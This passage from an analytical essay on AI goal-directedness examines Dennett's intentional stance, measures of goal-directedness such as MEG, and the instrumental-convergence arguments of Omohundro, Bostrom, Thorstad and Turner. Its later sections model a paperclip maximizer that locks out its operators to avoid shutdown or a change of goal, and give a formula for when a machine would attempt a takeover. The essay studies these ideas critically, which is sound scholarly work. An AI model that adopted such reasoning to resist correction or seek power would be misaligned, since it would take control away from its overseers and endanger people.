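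The absence of a will does count against a stronger conclusion, that a machine might turn on us for ends entirely its own. The passage on slavery hints at this conclusion, but Wiener doesn't argue for it. Samuel could block the conclusion Wiener does argue for only by rejecting one of the five steps, and "it has no will" doesn't deny any of them. John Searle's later claim that machines have no motives raises the same question of which step it is supposed to block.

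Samuel's 1959 article suggests a better reply. If the learning process was going wrong, he could restore the program to an earlier condition by hand, and a lost game of checkers did no damage in the meantime. If people used learning machines only where they had time to notice mistakes and the mistakes did little harm, the condition in Wiener's warning would never be met. Whether this reply works depends on how factories and armies actually use their machines, and a debate about the will would do little to settle that.

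Two decades later, Samuel returned to the dispute in comments he sent to the mathematician P. R. Masani. Samuel (1981) writes that Wiener developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation", and that those fears had turned out to be largely unjustified. He prefers a 1952 paper in which Wiener concluded that the dangers of the machine are not those of an independent will but those of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", a conclusion Samuel calls "still valid".

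However, the 1952 statement is very close to the 1960 argument, since a factory that ruins its owner by making too many bottles embodies his shortcomings and has no will of its own. According to Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*, Wiener had already written in a 1949 draft for the *New York Times* that machines will do what we ask and not what we ought to ask. His view of the danger therefore seems to have changed less than Samuel thought. He may instead have changed his estimate of what machines could do, since Samuel himself attributes the calm of the 1952 paper to a belief that computers would always be severely limited.

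Samuel also complains that people who share Wiener's outlook blame the computer for human failings. He is probably right that humans are to blame if a war machine follows badly chosen rules, but that doesn't make the country it was supposed to defend any safer.

### From a wrong purpose to a search for power

Samuel's reply allows for "subsidiary intentions", and his program had something like them. In the 1959 article, he says that the terms with small weights measure intermediate goals, and that achieving these goals suggests the more important terms will improve later. For example, the program might seek freedom to move because this tends to win pieces, and winning pieces tends to win games. So a machine without a will can pursue one thing as a means to another, and can learn for itself how much weight to give the means. This raises the question of whether those means could include power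 over people.

They could not for the checkers program, because its goal ranks only positions on the board. Samuel remarks that if the program could look far enough ahead, the only test it would need is "Is the machine still in the game?" Here "still in the game" just means having a legal move left, though it sounds like a concern for survival. When the program calculated that it would lose, it conceded. The scoring formula included no penalty for someone switching the computer off mid-game or for Samuel changing the weights.

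Wiener's bottle factory is similar. Once the owner finds out about the unsold bottles, he can stop production, and Wiener gives no reason to think that the factory would hide the stock or lock him out. It could do that only if it could model and influence the owner's decisions. Even then, Wiener would need an instrumental convergence argument to show that the goal of maximum productivity would lead the factory to resist the owner, and he doesn't give one in 1960.

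*TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, likewise describes Wiener's worry as the difficulty of making a machine's purpose match what people actually prefer. It credits I. J. Good, writing in 1966, with adding the threat that machines might rapidly improve themselves until people lost control of them.

The harm in Wiener's cases can still be enormous. A war machine that destroyed a country would exceed Carlsmith's threshold of a trillion dollars in damage, but it would not satisfy his premise about power-seeking. It might win the war by the rules it was given for scoring, then do nothing further, even to prevent someone from switching it off.

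## The chess program and goals as predictors of behaviour

An opponent of Samuel's checkers program could predict that it would avoid losing pieces for nothing without seeing its scoring formula, just by asking what a player who wanted to win would do. This is a prediction from a stance goal, and it works equally well for someone who agrees with Samuel that the machine has no will. Dennett first explained this kind of prediction with a chess computer.

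### Three ways to predict a move

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, describes three strategies for predicting the computer's next move:

- *The physical stance.* We work out the move from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature, tracing the effects of the input through every circuit until the machine prints its reply. Dennett thinks this would be pointless and enormously laborious, though possible in principle. In practice, people keep the physical stance for breakdowns, as when they predict that a flooded machine won't start.
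- *The design stance.* We follow the program's instructions and see what they lead to. We don't need to know what the machine consists of, but we do assume that every part does its job. In the same way, we predict that a typewriter's bell will ring as the carriage nears the margin.
- *The intentional stance.* We work out the best move, given the rules and goals of chess, and expect the machine to make it. This assumes that the machine works as its designers intended, and also that they designed it well.

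In 1971, Dennett already thought that the best chess computers were too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, and that an opponent's best hope was to treat the computer rather like an intelligent human player. But the same person might take the intentional stance when playing against the computer, the design stance when improving its program and the physical stance when repairing it.

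To use the intentional stance, we need to know the machine's goals, the constraints on it and the information it has. In chess the goals include checkmate, winning pieces and defence, each with some weight, and the constraints are the rules and the starting position. The information may include more than the position on the board. For example, to predict whether the computer will set a trap that works only against someone who can't see four moves ahead, we need to know whether it has information about how far ahead its opponent can see.

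These predictions are riskier than those from the design stance, because they fail if the machine works perfectly but its designers left a weakness in its play. They are also less precise. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, says that a typical chess position allows many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen are reasonable. We often can't predict from the intentional stance which of these the program will choose, but we can rule out most of the other legal moves, even if we know nothing about the program.

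In 1971, Dennett says that his definition doesn't require the computer to really want to win. We would make the same predictions whether we spoke of its desires or its "goal-specifications". By 1981 he makes the stronger claim that any system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in great quantity from the intentional stance is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". This conflicts with Searle's view, but the 1971 claim is enough if we only want to predict what a machine will do.

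### The lectern and the thermostat

If successful prediction is all that a stance goal requires, almost anything might seem to have one. Dennett raises this problem himself, using the lectern he is speaking from as an example. We could suppose that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with this belief and desire would stay put, so we would correctly predict that the lectern will not move.

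Dennett denies that the lectern has beliefs and desires because attributing them to it doesn't help us predict what it will do. We already knew that it would do nothing, and we made up a belief and a desire to fit. With people, animals and chess computers, attributing beliefs and desires is often the only practical way to predict behaviour.

The thermostat is a less extreme case, though Dennett doubts that it has any concept of heat, because the same device could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if we connected it to different sensors and controls. He therefore suggests saying only that the thermostat can believe that some A is too F or too G, and that if it wants A to be more F, it does K.

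Dennett then imagines adding to the device. We give it an eye that can recognise shivering people, and enough geography to conclude it is probably somewhere cold if it learns it is in Winnipeg in December. We let it choose its fuel, buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. Each addition makes it harder to install the device in a train and have it work. Eventually its states have practically only one sensible interpretation, and we say it has beliefs about heat and about this room. Dennett thinks there is no magic moment when this happens.

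The improved thermostat is also closer to the systems in the risk arguments, because it acquires a resource to help keep the room warm. Once a machine's goal is definite enough to be about this particular room, the machine also has many more ways of pursuing it.

A critic might say that the difference between the lectern and the chess computer only reflects our ignorance. Dennett considers a version of this objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Suppose Martians could predict everything we do by calculating the movements of our particles. They would not need to attribute beliefs and desires to us, just as an engineer does not need to attribute them to a thermostat. Would we then have no beliefs from their point of view?

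Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something real. They could predict exactly how a stockbroker will move his fingers as he telephones an order for 500 shares. But many other finger movements, or an order from another broker, would have had the same effect on the market, and the calculation doesn't reveal what all these cases have in common. Similarly, the prediction "it will save its queen" covers a chess computer that prints its move, one that displays it on a screen and one that moves the piece with a mechanical arm. Dennett says we are free to take the intentional stance or not, but how well it works is an objective fact.

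### How a pattern can be real and imperfect

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, makes this idea more exact with pictures of black and white dots. Each picture started as ten rows of ninety dots, and each row alternated ten black dots with ten white, starting with black, to form five black bars. He had a computer corrupt the pictures to different degrees.

We can always transmit such a picture by giving the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits. If only a few dots are wrong, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer bits. As the errors increase, the list of exceptions grows, until describing the bars no longer saves any bits. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

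A pattern can therefore be real but imperfect. If a random quarter of the dots have the wrong colour, an efficient code still needs only about 730 bits on average, plus a few more to describe the bars.

The same reasoning applies to chess. Dennett estimates that the intentional stance can usually eliminate about 90 per cent of the legal moves. Suppose there are 40 legal moves at each turn, and the stance narrows them to four equally likely ones that always include the computer's choice. Recording that choice then takes 2 bits instead of about 5.3. Over 40 turns, attributing the goal of winning shortens the record by about 130 bits. We have to add a description of the goal and the rules, but we can reuse it for later games.

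Dennett also considers naming one of the pictures "F" and transmitting it as a single letter. This doesn't work as a general way to compress pictures, because the system would need a name for every possible picture, and those names would have to be as long as the dot-by-dot lists.

### Good explanatory reasons

On Dennett's definition, to be an intentional system is simply to be predictable from the intentional stance. The philosopher Christian List thinks this makes agency depend too much on the interpreter. In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), he keeps the test but treats it as evidence of agency. A driving licence is evidence that someone can drive, but being able to drive isn't the same thing as having a licence. Similarly, if we can explain a system well only by treating it as an agent, this is evidence that it really is one.

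List asks whether we have "good explanatory reasons" to view a system as an agent, not just whether we can interpret it as one. He also asks whether its goals and other intentional states make a difference to its actions. He calls a state a difference-making cause if the system wouldn't have acted as it did without that state, and would act the same way in other similar circumstances with it. His paper is about free will, and he doesn't try to settle which existing machines meet his conditions.

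Dennett and List would both expect a chess computer to save its queen, so it hardly matters for a chess match which of them is right. List's version has an advantage for the risk arguments because it treats predictive success only as evidence of a goal. Such evidence can mislead us, which gives us a reason to investigate what produces the behaviour. Someone who accepts Dennett's definition can still investigate this, but can more easily think that there is nothing left to find out.

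### The triviality objection

A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. People sometimes describe a rational agent as something that maximises a utility function, but every system maximises one, because we can give a 1 to exactly what it did and a 0 to everything else. The lectern then maximises utility by standing still, and a program that picks its chess moves at random does so by making whichever moves it picks. If having a goal means only this, knowing that an AI has a goal doesn't help us predict what it will do.

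In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove that every system has at least one permissible interpretation, though it may be trivial. An interpretation specifies an environment that the system is taken to believe it is in and an event that would count as success. It is permissible if the system's behaviour would give it the best possible chance of success in that environment. An interpretation is trivial if, for instance, success is certain whatever the system does, since all behaviour is then equally good.

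We can't exclude such cases by requiring that the interpretation fit only this system's behaviour. McGregor and colleagues show that the systems with such an interpretation are exactly the deterministic ones, so a clock would qualify as easily as a chess program.

The objection succeeds against anyone who infers a goal from the mere existence of a utility function. It is weaker against stance goals, which have to be useful for prediction. To write down the utility function that the random program's 40 moves maximise, we have to specify all 40 moves, which takes as many bits as recording the game. The function also doesn't help us predict move 41. The hypothesis that a program is trying to win is much shorter, can turn out to be false, and helps us predict move 41.

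So a stance goal should count only if it predicts behaviour more efficiently than a bare record of the behaviour, the assumption that the system acts at random, or a description of the mechanism. For a thermostat, the goal of warming the room beats the first two, but an engineer can predict its behaviour just as well from the wiring diagram.

The third comparison is less straightforward for a chess program. Anyone who has a copy can run it and predict every move exactly, at least if the program uses no random numbers. Running the copy gives more accurate predictions than assuming the program is trying to win, but it doesn't help us predict a different program that also plays well. Which method takes less work therefore depends partly on whether we want to predict one machine or many. Arguments about future AI need to cover many machines, including some nobody has built, so they can't rely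 on running a copy.

### Measuring goal-directedness

Several researchers have tried to turn the comparison with rival descriptions into a formal test. In 2018, Laurent Orseau and colleagues published a method for distinguishing "agents" from "devices". According to *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), the method considers many possible utility functions and models an agent as something that usually takes the best action but occasionally acts at random. It then calculates the probability that the observed system is an agent rather than a device. Simpler utility functions start with a higher probability, so a utility function made up afterwards to fit the behaviour starts with a very low probability. The tests used only small grid worlds, according to *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024).

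In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Zachary Kenton and colleagues proposed a causal test instead. Roughly, an agent is a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. Suppose a mouse reaches some cheese by running left, and we rearrange the passages so that the right one leads there instead. A mouse that wants the cheese will learn to go right, whereas a clockwork mouse will keep running left. MacDermott and colleagues object that this method requires someone to label parts of the causal model by hand, and that it only separates agents from non-agents, without measuring degrees of agency.

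Their own measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), does allow degrees. Its basic idea is that a system is directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict its decisions by supposing that it pursues that goal. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Choose the decisions to study and a utility function that the system might be maximising.
2. For each level of success that is possible, find the most random behaviour that achieves this level on average. This avoids assuming any regularity that the goal doesn't explain, and it allows for systems that pursue the goal badly.
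3. Of all these behaviours, take the one that best predicts what the system actually does.
4. Subtract how well we could have predicted the decisions by assuming that every action was equally likely.

In symbols,

MEG = max E[ Σ ( log *q*(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*) ) ].

Here *d* is a decision the system makes, *s* is the information it has at the time, and *n* is the number of actions available. *q*(*d* | *s*) is the probability that a behaviour from step 2 gives to that decision. Σ sums over the decisions, E averages over what the system really does, and "max" means we use the *q* that gives the highest result.

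Suppose a system has two actions and takes the one that serves the goal 90 per cent of the time. For a single decision, each *q* in step 2 makes the probability of an action proportional to e^(*βu*), where *u* is the action's expected utility and *β* measures how rational the system is. If success is worth 1 and failure −1, the two probabilities are in the ratio e^(2*β*) to 1. The best prediction has the ratio 9 to 1, so *β* is about 1.1. With logarithms to base 2, which give an answer in bits, the score is

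0.9 log 0.9 + 0.1 log 0.1 − log 0.5 = −0.137 − 0.332 + 1 = 0.531.

A system that always takes the right action scores 1 bit, and one that chooses by tossing a coin scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. It scores 0.19 using natural logarithms, or about 0.28 bits.

The score is closely related to Dennett's dots. Imagine that we want to record 900 decisions of this kind as briefly as possible.

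| How often the system serves the goal | Score per decision, in bits | Bits needed to record 900 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 422 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 730 |
| 50% | 0 | 900 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 422 |
| 0% | 1 | 0 |

The last column leaves out the few bits we need to describe the goal itself. Each row's score is the fraction of the full 900 bits that we save by knowing the goal. The 75 per cent row is for the picture with a quarter of its dots wrong.

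In the bottom row, a system that always defeats a goal gets the highest possible score for it, which may look like a mistake. MacDermott and colleagues point out that consistent failure is as unlikely to be an accident as consistent success. They mention the option of giving such systems a negative score, but keep the simpler version.

The measure excludes Dennett's lectern, which scores 0 because it can do only one thing and chance predicts that perfectly. His thermostat has two actions and always takes the right one, so it scores a full bit per decision, the highest score possible for a system with two choices. The measure formalises only part of the reply to the triviality objection, because it compares the goal's predictions with chance but not with those of a simple mechanism, such as the thermostat's wiring diagram.

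To deal with utility functions made up to fit the behaviour, MacDermott and colleagues let us specify what the goal may be about, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, and leave out the system's own actions. If we included those actions, every deterministic system would get the maximum score for wanting to do exactly what it does. They therefore think that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces would tell us little.

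### What the tests found

MacDermott and colleagues tested their measure in a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent has to get from the top left corner to the top right without stepping onto a cliff along the top edge, while a wind sometimes blows it an extra square towards the cliff. In the first experiment, they made the agent act at random more and more often. Its score for the intended goal fell towards zero, and so did its score when they searched for the utility function that best fitted its behaviour. This suggests that the search wasn't just finding a goal in random behaviour.

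The second experiment made the task easier by enlarging the goal area from one square to as many as four along each edge. The agent still behaved perfectly, but its score for the intended goal fell, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence of a goal. When the search for the best-fitting utility function was repeated, the score stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and so looked strongly directed at those in particular. Even in this tiny world, the goal that best predicted the agent's behaviour was narrower than the one it had learned to satisfy.

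It is also hard to tell final goals from instrumental ones. Suppose a chess program's present moves can affect the result only through the position ten moves from now. MacDermott and colleagues prove that, in such cases, a system must score at least as high for the intermediate state as for the final one. As they put it, an agent with a goal about next week must also be goal-directed about tomorrow. This helps anyone who wants to detect long-term goals early, but it also means that a high score for acquiring some resource wouldn't show whether the system valued the resource for its own sake.

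A low score is also hard to interpret, because the system may have a goal about something we didn't think to measure. To calculate the score, we have to try out different behaviours in the system's environment, so records of past behaviour aren't enough. The calculation may also take too much computing power for complicated environments.

Xu and Rivera made an early attempt to measure how goal-directed language models are. They started from the idea that reaching a rare reward takes more foresight than collecting frequent ones. In small random environments with ten states and four actions, they trained a classifier to distinguish behaviour that was optimal for some reward from randomly generated behaviour. The most useful feature for the classifier was whether the system took actions that left it in the same state. Behaviour rated as more goal-directed did this less and kept more states within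 reach, which other researchers had associated with seeking power.

Xu and Rivera then trained copies of Meta's language model LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems. For some copies, the training signal came from every token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and for others from just one random token. A classifier learned to use the models' internal activity to distinguish the two kinds, and still could when they retrained the models on a different set of problems. It also placed models that had learned from ten tokens between the other two groups.

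This shows that the training signal leaves a detectable trace inside the model. It is much less clear that the trace is a goal. An agent in a maze with a single distant reward has to plan a route to it, but predicting one random token in a text doesn't obviously require more foresight than predicting all of them. Xu and Rivera call their evidence preliminary, and the analogy between rare rewards and rare training signals probably needs the most support.

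### The overturned chessboard

Suppose a chess program is about to win when its opponent overturns the table. A human player would protest or put the pieces back. The program does nothing, although it could have answered any defence its opponent tried on the board. It may still have the position in memory and be waiting for the opponent's next move.

This is because the program's goal ranks only chess positions. A heap of pieces on the floor isn't a position, so the goal doesn't rank it as good or bad. Dennett himself says a chess computer's rationality is "pinched and artificial", since it is just a machine for playing chess and no person or animal is just that.

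We can make this more precise by giving a win the value 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. If the program's designers gave an abandoned game no value, the program has no reason to prevent one. If they gave it −1, an overturned table is as bad as being checkmated. Even then, the program will try to prevent this only if it can predict that people sometimes overturn tables and can do something to stop them, such as holding on to the table with a mechanical arm.

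A goal can be broader than it sounds. "Win this game of chess" can cover events away from the board, because nobody wins an interrupted game. If every outcome except a win counts as a failure, the goal ranks overturned tables, power cuts and anything else that could end the game below a win. A planner with this goal, a broad enough model of the world and suitable means of acting might have a reason to guard its power supply. If the goal ranks only the ways a game can end under the rules, even a very clever planner has no such reason.

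We can't learn from ordinary games of chess which of these goals a program has, because the same moves serve both as long as nobody interferes. The formal measure doesn't help either. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores zero for a goal that its decisions can't affect. A program without an arm would score zero for keeping the table upright, but that score doesn't predict what the program would do if we gave it an arm.

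Taking the intentional stance may even lead us to assume too wide a scope. Dennett's basic rule is to attribute the desires a system ought to have, and for people his list begins with survival. In 1971, he wrote that we could also assume creatures on a distant planet don't normally want to be destroyed, if natural selection had shaped them. A chess computer doesn't have this history. Its designers selected it for good moves, so we need some other reason to attribute a desire to survive to it.

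### From familiar positions to new ones

In a comment on *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah asks whether the stance can support the predictions about new situations that takeover arguments rely on. Suppose that calling a system an agent means only that the intentional stance reliably predicts its behaviour. The stance has worked in the situations we have observed, but it did not predict human extinction in any of them. Shah asks why we should expect it to work in a situation where it does predict extinction. He thinks that the stance explains our concept of an agent but that arguments about AI risk need something more. This might be knowledge of the system's mechanism, a trend in the evidence, or an analysis of which solutions training tends to produce.

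The post's author replies that we could require a goal to also predict behaviour in new kinds of situation. But he accepts that we would need further assumptions about how the system works to know that it does, and Shah agrees.

Chess can show why the mechanism matters. Three programs could play the usual openings equally well in different ways. One looks up its moves in a table. Another has learned from many games to respond to familiar arrangements of pieces, without looking ahead. The third uses the rules to work out where its moves could lead, and chooses between the results. In these openings, we can predict all three equally well by assuming that they are trying to win.

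Suppose we change the rules so that stalemate, normally a draw, counts as a win for the player who forces it, and we enter the new rule into the three programs wherever they have a place for it. The first program's table has no such place, so it plays as before. The second will probably go on making moves that used to be good. The third can start forcing stalemates at once, even if it has never played a game under the new rule. We would have been right to extrapolate from the third program's goal, but we could have known that in advance only by examining its structure.

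One part of this structure is a goal that the program stores separately from its knowledge of chess and uses in every position. We can check for this by reversing the goal, as Samuel could by changing the sign of *P*. The program should then try to lose in both openings and endgames. List asks for this sort of difference-making. The program also needs a model that remains accurate in the new situation and a search that includes the relevant actions. The third program has all of this for chess under unusual rules, but none of it for overturned tables. Like Samuel's program, it also wouldn't resist if we reversed its goal.

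Dennett gives a reason to think that we can sometimes infer such a structure from behaviour alone. As a system has to handle more kinds of input, the number of cases grows so fast that no finite machine could store a separate response to each. A machine that still handles them must use some compact general method. If a chess program keeps playing well in positions it has never encountered, it must be calculating or generalising somehow.

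But the compact method could be a collection of shortcuts that work in nearly all the positions that arise in practice, rather than a search guided by a goal. Dennett thinks it is beyond serious doubt that people's behaviour fits a pattern of beliefs and desires. He treats the claim that a matching pattern exists in their brains as a separate empirical claim, and thinks some version of it is probably true.

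Training might provide another reason to extrapolate. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) consider an agent that learned from rewards but receives none after deployment. They call its utility "a kind of fiction", but say that the agent still acts as if it were maximising its training reward, so we can use that reward to predict what it does. They acknowledge that this is less useful when someone feeds the system misleading inputs, or when it changes into something less like an agent.

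Even without such changes, training may not determine which goal we should extrapolate. Carlsmith's maze-solver, for example, could be looking for the exit or for the green arrow. MacDermott and colleagues similarly distinguish true goals, which predict behaviour across changes of environment, from spurious ones, which happen to predict it in one environment. They suggest that interventions like Kenton's might separate the two.

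They also suggest looking inside the system. This is fairly easy with a conventional chess program, because a programmer can find the lines of code that assign a value to checkmate. A neural network's behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical weights adjusted during training, and nobody wrote a line of code specifying its goal. If researchers could work out what algorithm the weights implement, they might discover what the system's goal is about and whether it would stay the same in new conditions. In 2024, MacDermott and colleagues thought this research was still at an early stage and that measuring behaviour was more practical for now.

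## The paperclip maximizer and the steps that need a goal

A paperclip maximizer is an imaginary machine that always takes the action it predicts will lead to the most paperclips. Like a chess program, it chooses its actions by looking ahead, but its goal ranks states of the whole world, not just positions on a board. Tarsney traces the example to a 2003 paper by Bostrom. The example is useful because we know exactly what the machine's goal is, so we can see what follows from the goal alone and what needs a further assumption.

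### From harmless goals to drives

The computer scientist Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that an AI system with a harmless goal can still be harmful, because sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" will have certain drives. By a drive he means a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it.

The drives on his list come in order. Goal-seeking systems will tend to model their own operation and improve themselves. Systems that improve themselves will then clarify their goals, represent them as utility functions and try to act as economically rational agents. As a result, almost all of them will protect their utility functions from modification and their measures of utility from corruption. They will also protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently. His argument for the later drives therefore depends on the early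 ones, which turn a goal-seeker with unclear goals into something like the paperclip maximizer. If a system never begins this process, we need another reason to expect the later drives.

Bostrom's 2012 version adds the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means and ends. So Bostrom can imagine a very intelligent machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. He even allows for intelligent systems so alien that nothing in them clearly corresponds to human beliefs and desires. Samuel's objection that machines have no will of their own therefore doesn't conflict with anything Bostrom assumes.

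### The argument in four steps

For paperclips, the argument goes like this:

1. More resources would lead to more paperclips.
2. The machine will therefore seek resources.
3. It will resist people who try to switch it off or change its goal.
4. It will do these things to the point of taking over from humanity for good.

Step 1 is an instance of Thorstad's Goal Realization, and steps 2 and 3 are instances of Goal Pursuit. For the last step, Thorstad introduces Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the stronger claim that there are things many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue to such a degree that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

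The first step, Goal Realization, does not require a mind. If a paperclip takes a gram of wire, a tonne of wire makes a million paperclips and two tonnes make two million. This is true for a hand-cranked bending machine as well as for a superintelligence. It would still be true if the machine were broken and its owner had merely written "as many paperclips as possible" on a card beside it. Goal Realization concerns what would result from different circumstances, and how well those results meet some standard. The standard can come from a feedback goal or from a purpose that exists only in the owner's head.

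The second step needs a machine that selects means by their predicted results. Suppose the machine can bend 1,000 paperclips a day from the wire it has, or spend a day fetching better wire and bend 5,000 the next day. Over two days, bending on both days makes 2,000 paperclips, and fetching first makes 5,000. A machine that compares these totals will fetch the better wire, although nobody gave it the goal of having wire. A machine that counts only today's paperclips will compare 1,000 with 0 and never fetch the wire.

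A stance goal is enough for this step only if it predicts behaviour because the system makes comparisons of this kind. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, describes a machine made of a huge number of reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north". It might tidy a house reliably, and we could predict much of its behaviour by supposing it wanted the house tidy. But nothing in it searches for new ways to get a tidy house, so we shouldn't expect it to hire a cleaner or take the neighbours' vacuum cleaner. Grace calls such systems "weak pseudo-agents" and thinks many useful AI systems could be like this.

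A system can also seek a resource without working out that the resource would help. Thorstad mentions an agent that learned to open chests with keys and came to collect keys for their own sake, ignoring the chests where keys were plentiful. This is resource-seeking of a sort, but instrumental convergence doesn't explain it, because a planner that wanted open chests would have stopped once it had enough keys.

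For the third step, suppose that the operators intend to switch the machine off after the first day. Fetching wire would now lead to no paperclips. If the machine can lock the door without reducing the number of paperclips it can make, and its model includes the operators and the lock, then it predicts that locking the door and fetching wire will lead to 5,000 paperclips, more than any other plan. It locks the door because it predicts fewer paperclips if it is switched off, not because it fears being off.

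The machine also locks the door if the operators plan to change its goal to staples overnight, because it predicts that it would then make no paperclips on the second day. This depends on its judging the second day by the goal it has on the first. A machine that scored each day's output by its goal on that day would rate 5,000 staples after the change as highly as 5,000 paperclips without it, so it would have no reason to keep the operators out. The paperclip maximizer is not like this, because we defined it as caring only about paperclips. Whether training would produce a machine that judges the future by its present goal is a separate question.

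Bostrom thinks that for a software agent, keeping its goal is in a sense more fundamental than staying alive, because a program can make exact copies of itself. If ten copies of the maximizer are running, switching one off might reduce paperclip production only slightly, while changing the goal of all ten to making staples would end nearly all of it.

### How far the machine would go

Bostrom argues that a superintelligence's search for resources would have no natural end. If it had no serious rivals, it could launch a single self-copying spacecraft and gradually colonise much of the observable universe. Even if it cared only about what happened on its home planet, it could use the extra material to defend the planet or to calculate how best to use the planet's own resources.

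Bostrom makes a similar point about a machine with the modest goal of making 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there really are 32. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that it has miscounted, and each check cuts the remaining chance to a tenth. The first check raises the probability of success by 0.9 percentage points, the second by 0.09 and the third by 0.009. A machine that maximises this probability, and has no better use for its resources, will never stop. But Bostrom stipulates that the checks have no relevant downside. If each check counted against the goal as much as losing 0.05 percentage points of probability, the machine would stop after the second. It would also stop if its designers had built it to treat 99.9 per cent as enough.

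He also cautions that gathering more resources may not be worth the effort for machines that have no easy way to gather and use them, and that equally powerful rivals complicate matters in ways we don't fully understand.

Thorstad's objection to the last step is mostly about what else the machine values. To see how this matters, suppose that cooperating with people is worth *C* to the machine. An attempted takeover succeeds with probability *p* and is then worth *T* in paperclips, less *H*, the disvalue that the machine assigns to disempowering people. A failed attempt is worth nothing. The machine will attempt a takeover if

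*p*(*T* − *H*) > *C*.

Let *C* be 10, *T* be 1,000 and *p* be 0.02. The paperclip maximizer has an *H* of zero, so the attempt is worth 20. That is more than *C*, so the machine goes ahead. If *H* is 600, the attempt is worth 8, which is less than *C*, so the machine cooperates.

This restraint can fail in two ways, which correspond to Thorstad's two kinds of serious misalignment. In *catastrophic underweighting*, *H* is much too small. In *rapid swamping*, the machine can achieve so much of some other goal that this outweighs *H*. For example, if *T* rises to 2,000 while *H* stays at 600, the attempt is worth 28. The machine may also become more capable, which raises *p*. With *T* back at 1,000 and *p* at 0.05, the attempt is worth 20, though the machine cares about people as much as before. Even a machine that was certain to succeed would hold back if *H* were at least *T* − *C*, which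 is 990 here. With any smaller *H*, there is some level of capability at which the machine makes the attempt.

Thorstad thinks nobody has given a good reason to expect misalignment this severe. He argues that people once worried about misstated goals because they imagined having to write them into a machine as simple formulas, whereas language models understand a good deal about morality. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o what it would do as a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

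This is some evidence that a model can interpret an instruction without taking it absurdly literally. It is weak evidence about *H*, because a system may describe a moral consideration correctly without giving it much weight when it acts. The orthogonality thesis implies that a system can understand what people want without wanting it, but gives us no reason to think that this is usually the case.

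### Counting goals

In 2021, the computer scientist Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to make part of this argument mathematical in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, which Thorstad discusses at length.

Suppose a machine can shut down, which leads to outcome *S*, or stay on and then choose between outcomes *A*, *B* and *C*. We know nothing about its goal, so we draw a utility for each of the four outcomes independently from the same continuous distribution. Ties have probability zero, and each outcome is equally likely to have the highest utility. Shutting down is therefore best in a quarter of draws, and staying on is best in three quarters:

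P(max(*u*(*A*), *u*(*B*), *u*(*C*)) > *u*(*S*)) = 1 − 1/4 = 3/4.

We can get the same answer by assigning any four different utilities, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4, to the outcomes in all 24 possible ways. The highest utility goes to *S* in six cases and to one of the other outcomes in 18. Turner and colleagues define "most" goals in roughly this way, by counting how many rearrangements of a goal favour each option.

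They define the power of a position as, roughly, the best result a system could achieve from there, averaged over possible goals. If the utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average for *S* is 1/2, while the average for the best of *A*, *B* and *C* is 3/4. Staying on therefore gives the machine more power. Their general theorem covers longer sequences of choices. If the futures open from one position include a relabelled copy of the futures open from another, the first position gives at least as much power for most goals.

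The example shows that a goal can favour staying on without mentioning survival. None of the utilities rewards being on for its own sake. Staying on is usually better because it usually leads to the outcome with the highest utility, whatever that outcome is. This is a quantified version of Goal Realization. To predict the machine's behaviour, we must also assume that it finds and takes its best option, which is what "optimal" means in the title.

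The number is much weaker evidence about a trained system, because training doesn't pick goals at random. Thorstad gives the example of choosing whether to help an old lady across the street or rob her, outcomes he values at 1 and −100. Someone with those values swapped would rob her, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have been a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the options increases the number of arrangements of values that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit it. Similarly, if developers train a machine to accept shutdown and the training works, it will accept shutdown however many other outcomes there are.

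The count also depends on how we divide up the outcomes. Thorstad imagines replacing shutdown with Dreamland, where the machine can move between many harmless states, such as counting sheep, but can never leave. If Dreamland contains nine outcomes and waking life contains three, the same calculation gives the machine a nine in twelve chance of choosing Dreamland. By this reasoning, machines would mostly choose Dreamland, and we could solve the problem by telling them about it.

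A defender can reply that the nine kinds of sheep-counting should count as one outcome, because any sensible machine would value them about equally. The same reasoning then applies to *A*, *B* and *C*. If the machine cares only about paperclips and all three contain the same number, they also count as one outcome, and the chance that staying on is best falls to a half. A chess program whose goal ranks only board positions might be indifferent between all four outcomes. So the result of three quarters assumes that the goal's scope is wide enough to distinguish between the things the machine could do if it stayed on.

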